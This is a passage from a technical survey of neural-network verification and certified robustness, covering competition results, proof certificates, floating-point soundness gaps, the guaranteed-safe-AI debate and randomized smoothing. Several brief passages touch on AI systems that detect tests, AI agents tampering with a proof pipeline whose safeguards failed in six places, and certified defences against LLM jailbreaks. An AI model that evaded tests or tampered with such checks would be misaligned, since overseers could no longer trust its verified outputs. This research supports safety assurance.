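
The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2025 benchmarks, from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Allowed change | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | Box around the rephrasings | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
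| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 per value | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Ranges of queries | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 | From a single pixel to the whole image | 17 | 1 | 0 |

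The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but the verifier settled every VGG16 task and only five eighths of the transformer tasks. A huge network is manageable if few of its units are unstable over the set of inputs, for instance because only a few pixels are allowed to change.

The VGG16 result covers only 18 tasks, and neither competition report states how much each pixel could change. The result shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but it does not show that VGG16 is robust to changes of 1/255 or 8/255.

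Vision transformers split a picture into patches and use attention to set how much each patch influences the others. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which makes its output harder to bound. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, multiplying the interval by itself gives −1 to 1, although x² is never negative. The benchmark's two transformers have only two or three layers and an ordinary accuracy of about 60 percent on CIFAR-10. Its designers removed most pictures that an attack could break or for which a CROWN-like method could easily find a proof, so the 125 proofs in 200 tasks do not measure certified accuracy.

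Another benchmark, Relusplitter, shows that the way a network is written affects verification. A program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units. In 2025 the winner settled 171 of the benchmark's 220 tasks.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. Certified training does this by including a loss calculated from guaranteed bounds on the network's scores, usually interval bounds, whereas adversarial training uses only the altered pictures that an attack finds. This loss pushes the network towards weights for which even simple bounds are tight.

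In the worked example, training might halve the weight of the first unit. The interval bound would then be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the verifier could prove the property without linear bounds or splitting. But the network would now compute a different function, whose output changes less with x. On real pictures, this reduced sensitivity can lower accuracy.

The classifiers that illustrated the choice of a pass mark earlier had certified training, with a mixture of attacks and interval bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe six of them, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each test picture. The results for four were:

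| Pictures and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At 8/255, the RobustBench leader has an ordinary accuracy of 93.7 percent and a robust accuracy of at most 73.7 percent. The 35.5 percent here is a proven minimum, but a developer who insists on proof at 8/255 currently has to accept a much less accurate classifier. Road signs may be easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10 pictures, but requiring proofs for 600 of 1,000 photographs at 8/255 is clearly ambitious.

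At 2/255, the wider network has lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but if all the undecided pictures turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.6 percent against 72.6. It may well be the more robust of the two, and the verifier ran out of time before it could show this. Across all six classifiers, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 pictures undecided. At 1,000 seconds each, these took about 35 days of computing.

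The 2026 benchmark built from these classifiers has 60 tasks that cover a range of difficulty. The winner settled 38 of them.

### Controllers in a closed loop

All the proofs so far concern a single run of a network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each decision changes the situation it faces next. To prove that two aircraft will stay apart, for example, the verifier also needs equations for how the aircraft move.

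Closed-loop verifiers calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. They start from a set of initial states, bound the controller's outputs over that set, use the equations of motion to bound the states at the next step, and repeat. If the reachable set never touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period analyzed. Each step slightly overestimates the set, and the next step starts from that overestimate, so the errors accumulate.

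*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of such tools, which covered four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers.

One benchmark is a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, analyzed the case where the pilot always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. They proved that the aircraft meets this requirement for the lowest of four initial rates of descent, and found violations for the other three. A test of single advisories could easily have missed these violations.

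In another benchmark, a robot has six seconds to drive around an obstacle to a goal, and its controller makes a new decision every 0.2 seconds. Researchers trained one controller in the ordinary way and another on whole sets of states, a form of certified training. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial states into 640 parts for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the set-trained one. A third tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the set-trained controller.

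Longer tasks and larger starting sets remain difficult to verify. Balancing a pole on a cart for ten seconds requires 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds. Only CORA verified this task, after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40 percent of its size, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original set. JuliaReach could verify a small drone's controller only after shrinking six starting ranges to a hundredth of their size, while CORA verified it for the full set in 33 seconds. No tool has verified the full version of a benchmark in which a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from another craft.

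The verdict also depends on how the tool models the loop. In a benchmark with a single pendulum, three tools proved the property and a fourth, immrax, found a violation. The three modeled a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, while immrax modeled one that reacts continuously.

### Language models

Neither competition includes a language model that writes text. The closest benchmark is safeNLP, but its proofs cover only the small network that classifies a language model's embeddings.

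Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size. A modest one, with 7 billion parameters, is about 90,000 times as large as the vision transformers on which the best verifier left three eighths of the tasks undecided. It also uses attention in every layer. Because it chooses one word at a time and feeds each choice back in, its errors could accumulate as they do in a control loop. Early papers such as *ZonoGPT* (2026) work towards methods for large GPT models. But even a faster verifier could not prove that a model never gives harmful answers, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

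The safeNLP designers suggest a more modest use for proofs, in which a small verified classifier screens the inputs to a larger system. For instance, a developer could prove that the classifier recognises every point in a box around known rephrasings of "Am I talking to a machine?" and have an ordinary program give a fixed, truthful reply. The guarantee would then not depend on the language model's answer, but it would cover only questions that fall inside the box.

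## Checking that a proof covers the deployed system

A verifier's finding that a property holds applies to a file describing a network, but people rely on a running system. An assessor should check whether the verifier made a mistake, whether the deployed computer's arithmetic matches the arithmetic used in the proof, and what the system contains besides the network.

### Wrong verdicts

Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 verification competition under two rules because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Rounding differences between the machines had slightly changed the networks' outputs. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property on the organisers' own machines. Under the lenient rule, it also counted if it came within a millionth of violating the property.

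| Tool | Incorrect results, strict rule | Incorrect results, lenient rule | Accepted proofs, strict rule | Accepted proofs, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

The other two tools, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, had no incorrect results under either rule. Each tool in the table lost exactly as many accepted proofs as it gained errors, so every extra error was a claimed proof rejected because of a near miss. Some of those proofs may have been correct for the property as written. Most of the errors came from SobolBox, which is unsound by design.

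In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones, according to Ladner and colleagues. NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect results, nnenum 58 and a new tool, Agate, 955. Agate's developer reports a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The incorrect results include missing and invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs because anyone can detect them by running the network.

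The counts can also miss false proofs, since the organisers usually notice one only when another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

Benchmarks with known answers can catch such errors. The competition's networks built from 3-SAT formulas are one example, because their designer knows which formulas have solutions. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted counterexamples in 26 small networks by training each one to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every planted counterexample that AutoAttack or a very long run of projected gradient descent could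 find, which left 206. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these cases is wrong.

On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" all nine false properties when they split on the states of units. Both tools calculated bounds with the same library, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of values with its average. The library treated the windows as sitting edge to edge and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did not. The developers have since fixed the bug. Running both tools as a cross-check would have given the same wrong answer twice, so it is worth finding out which libraries two verifiers share before treating their agreement as independent evidence. The 2023 version of Marabou also produced false proofs, and Zhou and colleagues could not establish why.

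### Proofs that a second program can check

A counterexample is its own evidence, but a claim that none exists needs a certificate, a record of the proof that a simpler program can check. Take the small network from the discussion of verifiers, with margin 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1. Its certificate begins by splitting the range at x = 0. In the right half the first unit outputs x. If b is the second unit's output, a counterexample would have to satisfy

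0.6 − x + b ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 − b ≤ 0,

where the second inequality holds because a ReLU never outputs less than its input. Adding the two gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. In the left half the first unit outputs 0, so a counterexample would need 0.6 + b ≤ 0. Since −b ≤ 0, adding gives 0.6 ≤ 0, which is also impossible.

The certificate lists the split and the weight of each inequality in the sums, which is always 1 here. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker confirms that the split covers the whole range and adds up the inequalities, without searching. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the sum for that part of the range won't give a contradiction and the user gets a warning, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains.

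The main drawback of certificates is their size. A certificate records every split, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) made certificates smaller by removing intermediate results that the final proof doesn't use. Their best method reduced certificate size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but the verifier took 7 to 20 percent longer. The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs, though its organisers describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

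The assessor must then trust the checker. Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in a language that lets developers both run the checker and prove its core correct. This is a sensible precaution, because checkers have bugs too. Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which concerns ordinary software, reports errors in three proof checkers and five solvers that could lead users to accept false results.

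### A certifier that is itself proved correct

If a certification method is simple enough, developers can prove the whole program correct and do without certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this with a program that calculates how fast a network's margins can change as its input changes. The program certifies an answer if no permitted change to the input could erase the margin. They had found two programming errors and a rounding problem in an earlier, unverified certifier of the same kind, any of which could make it certify answers that were not robust.

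Exact arithmetic made the preparation slow. It took 17 minutes for a handwritten-digit network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each answer took about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified 46.12 percent of the CIFAR-10 pictures, almost as many as the unverified program's 46.42 percent. But it accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms, and the CIFAR-10 network's ordinary accuracy was only 57.7 percent.

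*TorchLean* (2026) describes work on more general methods in Lean, a proof assistant. It includes a proof that interval bounds are sound, but a Lean version of the full search used by α,β-CROWN is still under development.

### Arithmetic on the deployed machine

Tobler and colleagues' proof assumes that the network itself calculates with exact numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, enough to store 2⁵³ but not 2⁵³ + 1, which the computer rounds to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, it therefore calculates

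2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

Each layer of a network adds up many products, and the order of addition can change the result. That order can depend on the processor and the software, and can even vary between runs.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network but not for the deployed one. Their experiments confirmed this gap for every verifier they tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help unless the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic. They conclude that verification must cover the deployment environment, including numerical precision and the order of operations.

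The gap may be harmless for many ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched around the certified test images of three normally trained image classifiers, within the usual limits on changes, and found no false certificates because rounding errors were tiny compared with the margins. The certifier had not checked the size of those errors, so this is evidence about those three classifiers only.

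Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding. It calculates the most that rounding could shift the margin for any input in the perturbation set and adds this to the required margin. If permitted changes can lower the margin by 1.5 and rounding can lower it by another 0.2, the certifier requires a margin above 1.7.

Accounting for rounding error lowers certified accuracy only slightly on most networks. Certified accuracy fell from 95.40 to 95.17 percent on handwritten digits, but from 35.95 to 16.96 percent on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding error in a higher-precision run before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52 percent. The checks take milliseconds per picture. The certified accuracy of an older tool, ERAN, fell from 41.26 to 3.00 percent on the same pictures, even though Murray counted only part of its rounding error.

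All these figures are for 32-bit arithmetic. Neither tool certified anything with 16-bit numbers, so a developer who switches to a smaller number format to save memory may lose the whole guarantee. Murray's theory also assumes standard rounding rules, which some specialised processors don't follow. A computer has checked the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. Tobler and colleagues' certifier has the opposite weakness, and Murray leaves combining the two guarantees to future work.

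### What the proof leaves out

A correct proof about a network may not cover the deployed system, which can alter images before the network receives them. Suppose the road-sign system divides each pixel value by 0.25, a common kind of rescaling. Any change in the photograph is then four times as large at the network's input, so a proof that allows changes of up to 8/255 at the input covers changes of only up to 2/255 in the photograph. An assessor can catch this by running the same photographs through the deployed system and the verified file and comparing the results at each stage. Including the rescaling in the verified network fixes the mismatch.

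Cameras and other sensors are harder to include in a proof. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The benchmark's designers attached a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing the surroundings, so a verifier can check the steering for whole ranges of positions. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and a real image may show rain on the lens or a vehicle on the taxiway.

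Sometimes the verified network is a substitute for the original. A benchmark on database indexes replaces a tree of several networks with one larger network, because verifiers could not easily handle switching between the smaller networks. The object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network. These substitutes are reasonable for comparing verifiers, but results about them would not transfer to the original systems.

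Philipp's remedy for ordinary software is to list everything the proof assumes without checking, such as the programs that read input files. A tool compares part of this list with the code and reports any differences. For the road-sign system, a similar list would include the camera, the rescaling, the number format, the processor and the program that acts on the label.

### Proofs about ordinary software

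Developers can now prove more of the surrounding software correct. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a joint project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. For comparison, the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

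Such proofs could cover the software that decodes and rescales the photographs, but they do not supply a specification for the classifier. A classifier could satisfy every memory-safety property and still mislabel every sign. "The program never reads memory outside its own area" means the same thing for a photo decoder as for a payroll system, so developers can state it without describing what the program is for. To specify that the program labels every stop sign "stop", they would need a formal definition of which pixel arrays show a stop sign, and engineers train a network because nobody can write that definition.

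Robustness properties avoid the need for one, but only near photographs that a person has already labelled.

### The dispute over proof and advanced AI

Some researchers nevertheless want proof to be the main safeguard for AI systems far more capable than today's. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that the only way to guarantee safe and controllable artificial general intelligence is to build systems that provably meet their requirements. Even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Finding a proof may take great ability, but a short program can check it, so people could use proofs written by an AI they do not trust. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which would be easier to verify than the network.

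*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm per year. This approach has an advantage over testing when the system can detect tests, because the proof does not depend on how the system behaves during testing.

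Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. To prove that a machine will not hurt anyone, developers would need accurate rules for how everything relevant around it behaves, including people, and detailed measurements of its starting state. Dickson doubts that anyone can get these for the threats that matter most. The competition benchmarks show the difficulty on a small scale. One requires a proof that a drone's controller is stable, but replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proof would give little assurance about a real drone with a damaged propeller.

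Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to this criticism in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the guarantee was always relative to a world model, and that the model can represent its designers' uncertainty. For the drone, developers could allow a range of propeller strengths instead of assuming one value. This answers part of the objection, but each added range adds situations that the proof must cover, and the method helps only with kinds of damage that somebody thought to include.

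Later work supports the claim that AI can greatly reduce the effort needed to produce proofs. Besides the 123 libraries, Philipp had AI agents write all the code and proofs for a set of proof checkers, while a person reviewed only the specifications. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers in his main test. He also planted defects to test the safeguards. The checkers stopped every attack, but the tools meant to keep agents from tampering with the process failed in six places, which he then fixed. He adds that freezing a specification protects it from changes but does not make it correct.

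Making proofs easier to produce does not answer Dickson's objection, because only observation can show whether a world model is accurate. If the model correctly predicts 3,000 randomly chosen drone flights, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate is still about 1 in 1,000 flights. Proving that the chance of a crash within the model is one in a billion does not lower that limit. Proof is therefore most useful where engineers can build the surroundings to match the model, as they largely can with software and partly with hardware. It is least useful where the specification has to describe people or open country.

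## Certifying robustness with random noise or bounded sensitivity

Even the best verifier struggled with vision transformers of 76,000 parameters, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier can have thousands of times as many. Developers who want guarantees for networks of that size change the classifier rather than the verifier. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer with its most common prediction over many noisy copies of the input. Another method builds the network so that its scores cannot change by more than the input does. Both give a certified radius, an L2 distance within which no change to the input can change the prediction.

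### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee on which most later work relies. Other researchers had already proposed the method, but their proofs gave smaller radii. The procedure adds an independent random amount to every pixel value. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of these amounts, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For one photograph, the steps are:

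1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for that answer.
3. Calculate a lower limit p on the answer's true share of the vote, using a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit with a 0.1 percent chance of error.
4. If p is above one half, return the answer and the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be for a share p of a normal distribution to lie below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.96 for p = 0.975. The second batch of copies has to be new, because using the same votes to choose the winner and measure its share would overstate the share.

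Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 votes agree. The lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9. If 99,000 votes agree, the limit is 0.989 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.1. If 60,000 agree, the radius is only 0.12. A million unanimous votes would raise the radius only from 1.9 to 2.2, so a developer who wants a much larger radius has to add more noise.

### Why the radius holds

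The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and an attacker who alters the photograph shifts the whole cloud. Suppose we know only that the network classifies at least 98.9 percent of the original cloud as "stop". A guarantee must cover the worst case, so we have to assume that the copies classified as "stop" lie where the shift would lose the most "stop" votes.

The worst arrangement puts them where the moved cloud is thinnest relative to the original one, which is on the side away from the move. They fill everything up to a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For p = 0.989 and σ = 0.5, this boundary is 2.29 standard deviations, or about 1.15, from the photograph. If the attacker moves the photograph by 0.5, which is one standard deviation, the boundary is still 1.29 standard deviations ahead and "stop" keeps 90 percent of the vote. After a move of 1.0 it keeps 61 percent,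 and at about 1.15 it has exactly half. The worst-case share after a move of length d is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This share is above one half whenever d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The argument doesn't depend on the network's size or design, so it applies to any classifier that a computer can run many times. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger set, because a network with the flat boundary would produce the same votes on the original photograph, and its smoothed version would change its answer just outside the ball.

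### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the vote. The original network may still mislabel an image much closer to the input than the certified radius, so a developer who certifies the vote but deploys the network by itself has no guarantee.

The certificate also has a stated chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that even a 0.1 percent chance makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires many more noisy copies. The second point seems overstated. Reducing the allowed error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius for 100,000 unanimous votes only from 1.90 to 1.82, and the radius for 99,000 votes barely changes. An application that cannot accept any sampling error still needs a different method.

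Programming mistakes may be a bigger risk. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports an audit of the published code for AuditVotes, a method that discards noisy copies the network classifies with low confidence. The proof needs the share of all copies that are kept and labelled "stop", but the code calculated the share of kept copies that are labelled "stop". Suppose the program keeps 60,000 of 100,000 copies and 59,400 of those are "stop". The correct share is 59 percent, which gives a radius of about 0.11 at σ = 0.5. The code would use 99 percent and report a radius of about 1.1.

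### What smoothing costs

On a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying one picture took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without certifying it takes fewer votes, since the program only has to find the winner. With 100 votes, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12 percent of pictures, compared with 1 percent with 10,000 votes. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by moving a picture almost to the edge of its radius, where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate doesn't rule this out, and a missing answer may be nearly as bad as a wrong one for a car approaching a junction.

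Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. In the ImageNet experiments, ordinary accuracy fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 57 percent at 0.5 and 44 percent at 1.0. But using less noise limits the certified radius, which stays below 1 at σ = 0.25 even when the votes are unanimous. Developers reduce the loss of accuracy by training the network on noisy pictures or by removing noise from each copy before classifying it. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) showed that an existing diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, could clean the copies for an existing classifier without either being retrained.

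Smoothing is weak against attackers who may change every pixel slightly. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 12.2. Since 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of 3.81σ, the noise level σ would have to be at least 3.2 to cover this attack, which is more than three times the whole range from black to white. No classifier could recognise a sign through that much noise, so smoothing cannot meet the road-sign requirement set out earlier. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the gap between L2 certificates and robustness to strong L-infinity attacks as long-standing, and propose a defence that narrows it.

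### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than K × d. If a classifier's margin is m and the margin has constant K, an attacker must move the input by at least m/K to bring the margin to zero. The certified radius is therefore

R = m / K.

In the toy classifier with 900 pixels and weights of ±1/30, the squared weights add up to 1, so K = 1, and the photograph with a margin of 2 has a radius of 2. This radius is exact because the attack that changes every pixel by 1/15 in the worst direction moves the photograph by 30/15 = 2 and brings the margin to zero.

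Suppose a network outputs several scores, and moving the input by d moves the whole list of scores by at most d. An attacker wants to lower the correct score and raise another. The squares of these two changes add up to at most d², so the attacker does best by changing each score by d/√2. This reduces the margin by √2 × d, so a margin of m gives a radius of m/√2. For scores of 4, 2 and 1, the margin is 2 and the radius is about 1.4. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't increase the radius, because it also multiplies the sensitivity limit by ten.

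A tight K is hard to find for a deep network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4 and the certified radius is a quarter of what it should be. In a network with dozens of layers, this error can make the radius too small to be useful.

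LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, avoids most of the looseness by using layers that preserve distances or never increase them. Each block works as follows:

- Orthogonal matrices mix the features at each position in the picture. Such a matrix rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length.
- A shift moves a quarter of the features one position up, down, left or right, so that neighbouring parts of the picture can interact. Networks usually do this with convolutions, which combine neighbouring values using learned weights. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. The proof requires values pushed off one edge to reappear at the opposite edge.
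- The block replaces three quarters of the features with their absolute values. Taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart, and it lets the network compute something other than a linear function.

An ordinary training step would make the matrices no longer orthogonal. Earlier designs kept them orthogonal by rebuilding each one from unconstrained parameters at every step, which was slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies each existing matrix by a small rotation, which can be approximated with a few matrix multiplications, and removes the accumulated error after each pass through the training data.

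More efficient training allowed networks with 1 and 2 billion parameters, while the earlier networks in the ImageNet comparison had at most 86 million. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 rose from 14.2 to 22.4 percent. The gain seems to come mostly from width. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet categories, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, but going from 32 to 128 layers added less than one percentage point.

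The certificate needs a single run of the network and has no sampling error. But it assumes exact arithmetic, so a developer has to bound the rounding errors, as Murray's certifier does for smaller networks.

### Current certified accuracy

Several recent methods try to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network to treat a clean picture and its noisy copies alike, which removes the need for a separate cleaning step. With 10,000 votes on ImageNet, their smaller model certified a picture in 6 seconds, compared with almost 4 minutes for a diffusion model followed by a classifier.

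In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each picture. Without a safeguard, an attacker could alter the picture so that the program picks a different noise level, and the proof would no longer apply. They therefore choose the noise level with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two calculations share the permitted error. Certification takes about 60 percent longer than with ordinary smoothing.

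*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, June 2026) replaces the votes with a single run. The method first classifies 10,000 noisy copies of every training picture and records the vote shares. A second network learns to predict the winning class's share from the clean picture. The method then compares these predictions with measured shares on separate pictures to choose a safety allowance, which it subtracts from every prediction. If the network predicts a share of 0.95 and the allowance is 0.05, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.90) ≈ 0.32.

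| Pictures | Method | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lei and colleagues, smoothing | 83.6% | 73.4% at 0.25; 61.4% at 0.5; 39.2% at 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sun and colleagues, smoothing | 70.5% | 57.5% at 0.25; 45.3% at 0.5; 34.2% at 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Park and colleagues, one run | 70.3% | Main result is for any radius above 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, bounded sensitivity | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 68.6% at 0.28; 55.8% at 0.42 |
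| ImageNet | Lei and colleagues, smoothing | 77.4% | 64.0% at 0.5; 51.2% at 1.0; 32.6% at 2.0 |
| ImageNet | Sun and colleagues, smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% at 0.5; 48.0% at 1.0; 17.0% at 2.0 |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1.0 |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, trained for small radii | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many pictures at radius 1 as bounded sensitivity does. On CIFAR-10, the two approaches are close at small radii. Lei and colleagues used only 500 pictures from each collection, so a difference of three or four points could be due to chance. They also trained a separate model for each noise level, so a single classifier may not achieve every figure in a row.

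Dual Randomized Smoothing is meant to do well at all radii with one system. In experiments on ImageNet, an existing classifier with a fixed noise level of 0.5 did slightly better at every tested radius up to 1.5. At a radius of 2.0, the fixed-noise classifier certified nothing, while Dual Randomized Smoothing certified 17.0 percent. A developer who knows the required radius in advance may not need to vary the noise.

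The result from Park and colleagues is weaker than its place in the table suggests. In their main comparison, the guarantee may fail 25 percent of the time, not 0.1 percent. Ordinary smoothing with the same permitted error certified 70.9 percent, so the single run loses little accuracy. The more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only on average, over pictures like those used to set the allowance. In ordinary smoothing, the limit on error applies to each input separately, even if an attacker chose it. An attacker could search for pictures on which the second network overestimates the vote share, and a guarantee about the average would not rule out such pictures. The method's preparation also takes more computation than it saves until 50,000 to 100,000 queries have been run.

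Two other papers also reduce the computation needed for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise and makes certification almost ten times faster. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) computes full certificates less often and provides a guarantee that holds only on average.

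The L2 figures can be compared with the verifier's earlier results because a certificate for an L2 ball also covers any L-infinity box inside it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 2/255 moves the picture an L2 distance of 0.43, and changing each by 8/255 moves it 1.74. Lei and colleagues certified 61.4 percent at radius 0.5, not far below the 66.0 percent that certified training and a verifier achieved at 2/255. The gap is much larger for 8/255. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8 percent at radius 1.75, against 35.5 percent for the verifier.

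### Certificates for language-model prompts

Smoothing methods for text delete or replace parts of the prompt at random, because they can't add Gaussian noise to words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies prompts as safe or harmful by voting over random samples of their tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The radius is the number of tokens an attacker can change without changing the verdict.

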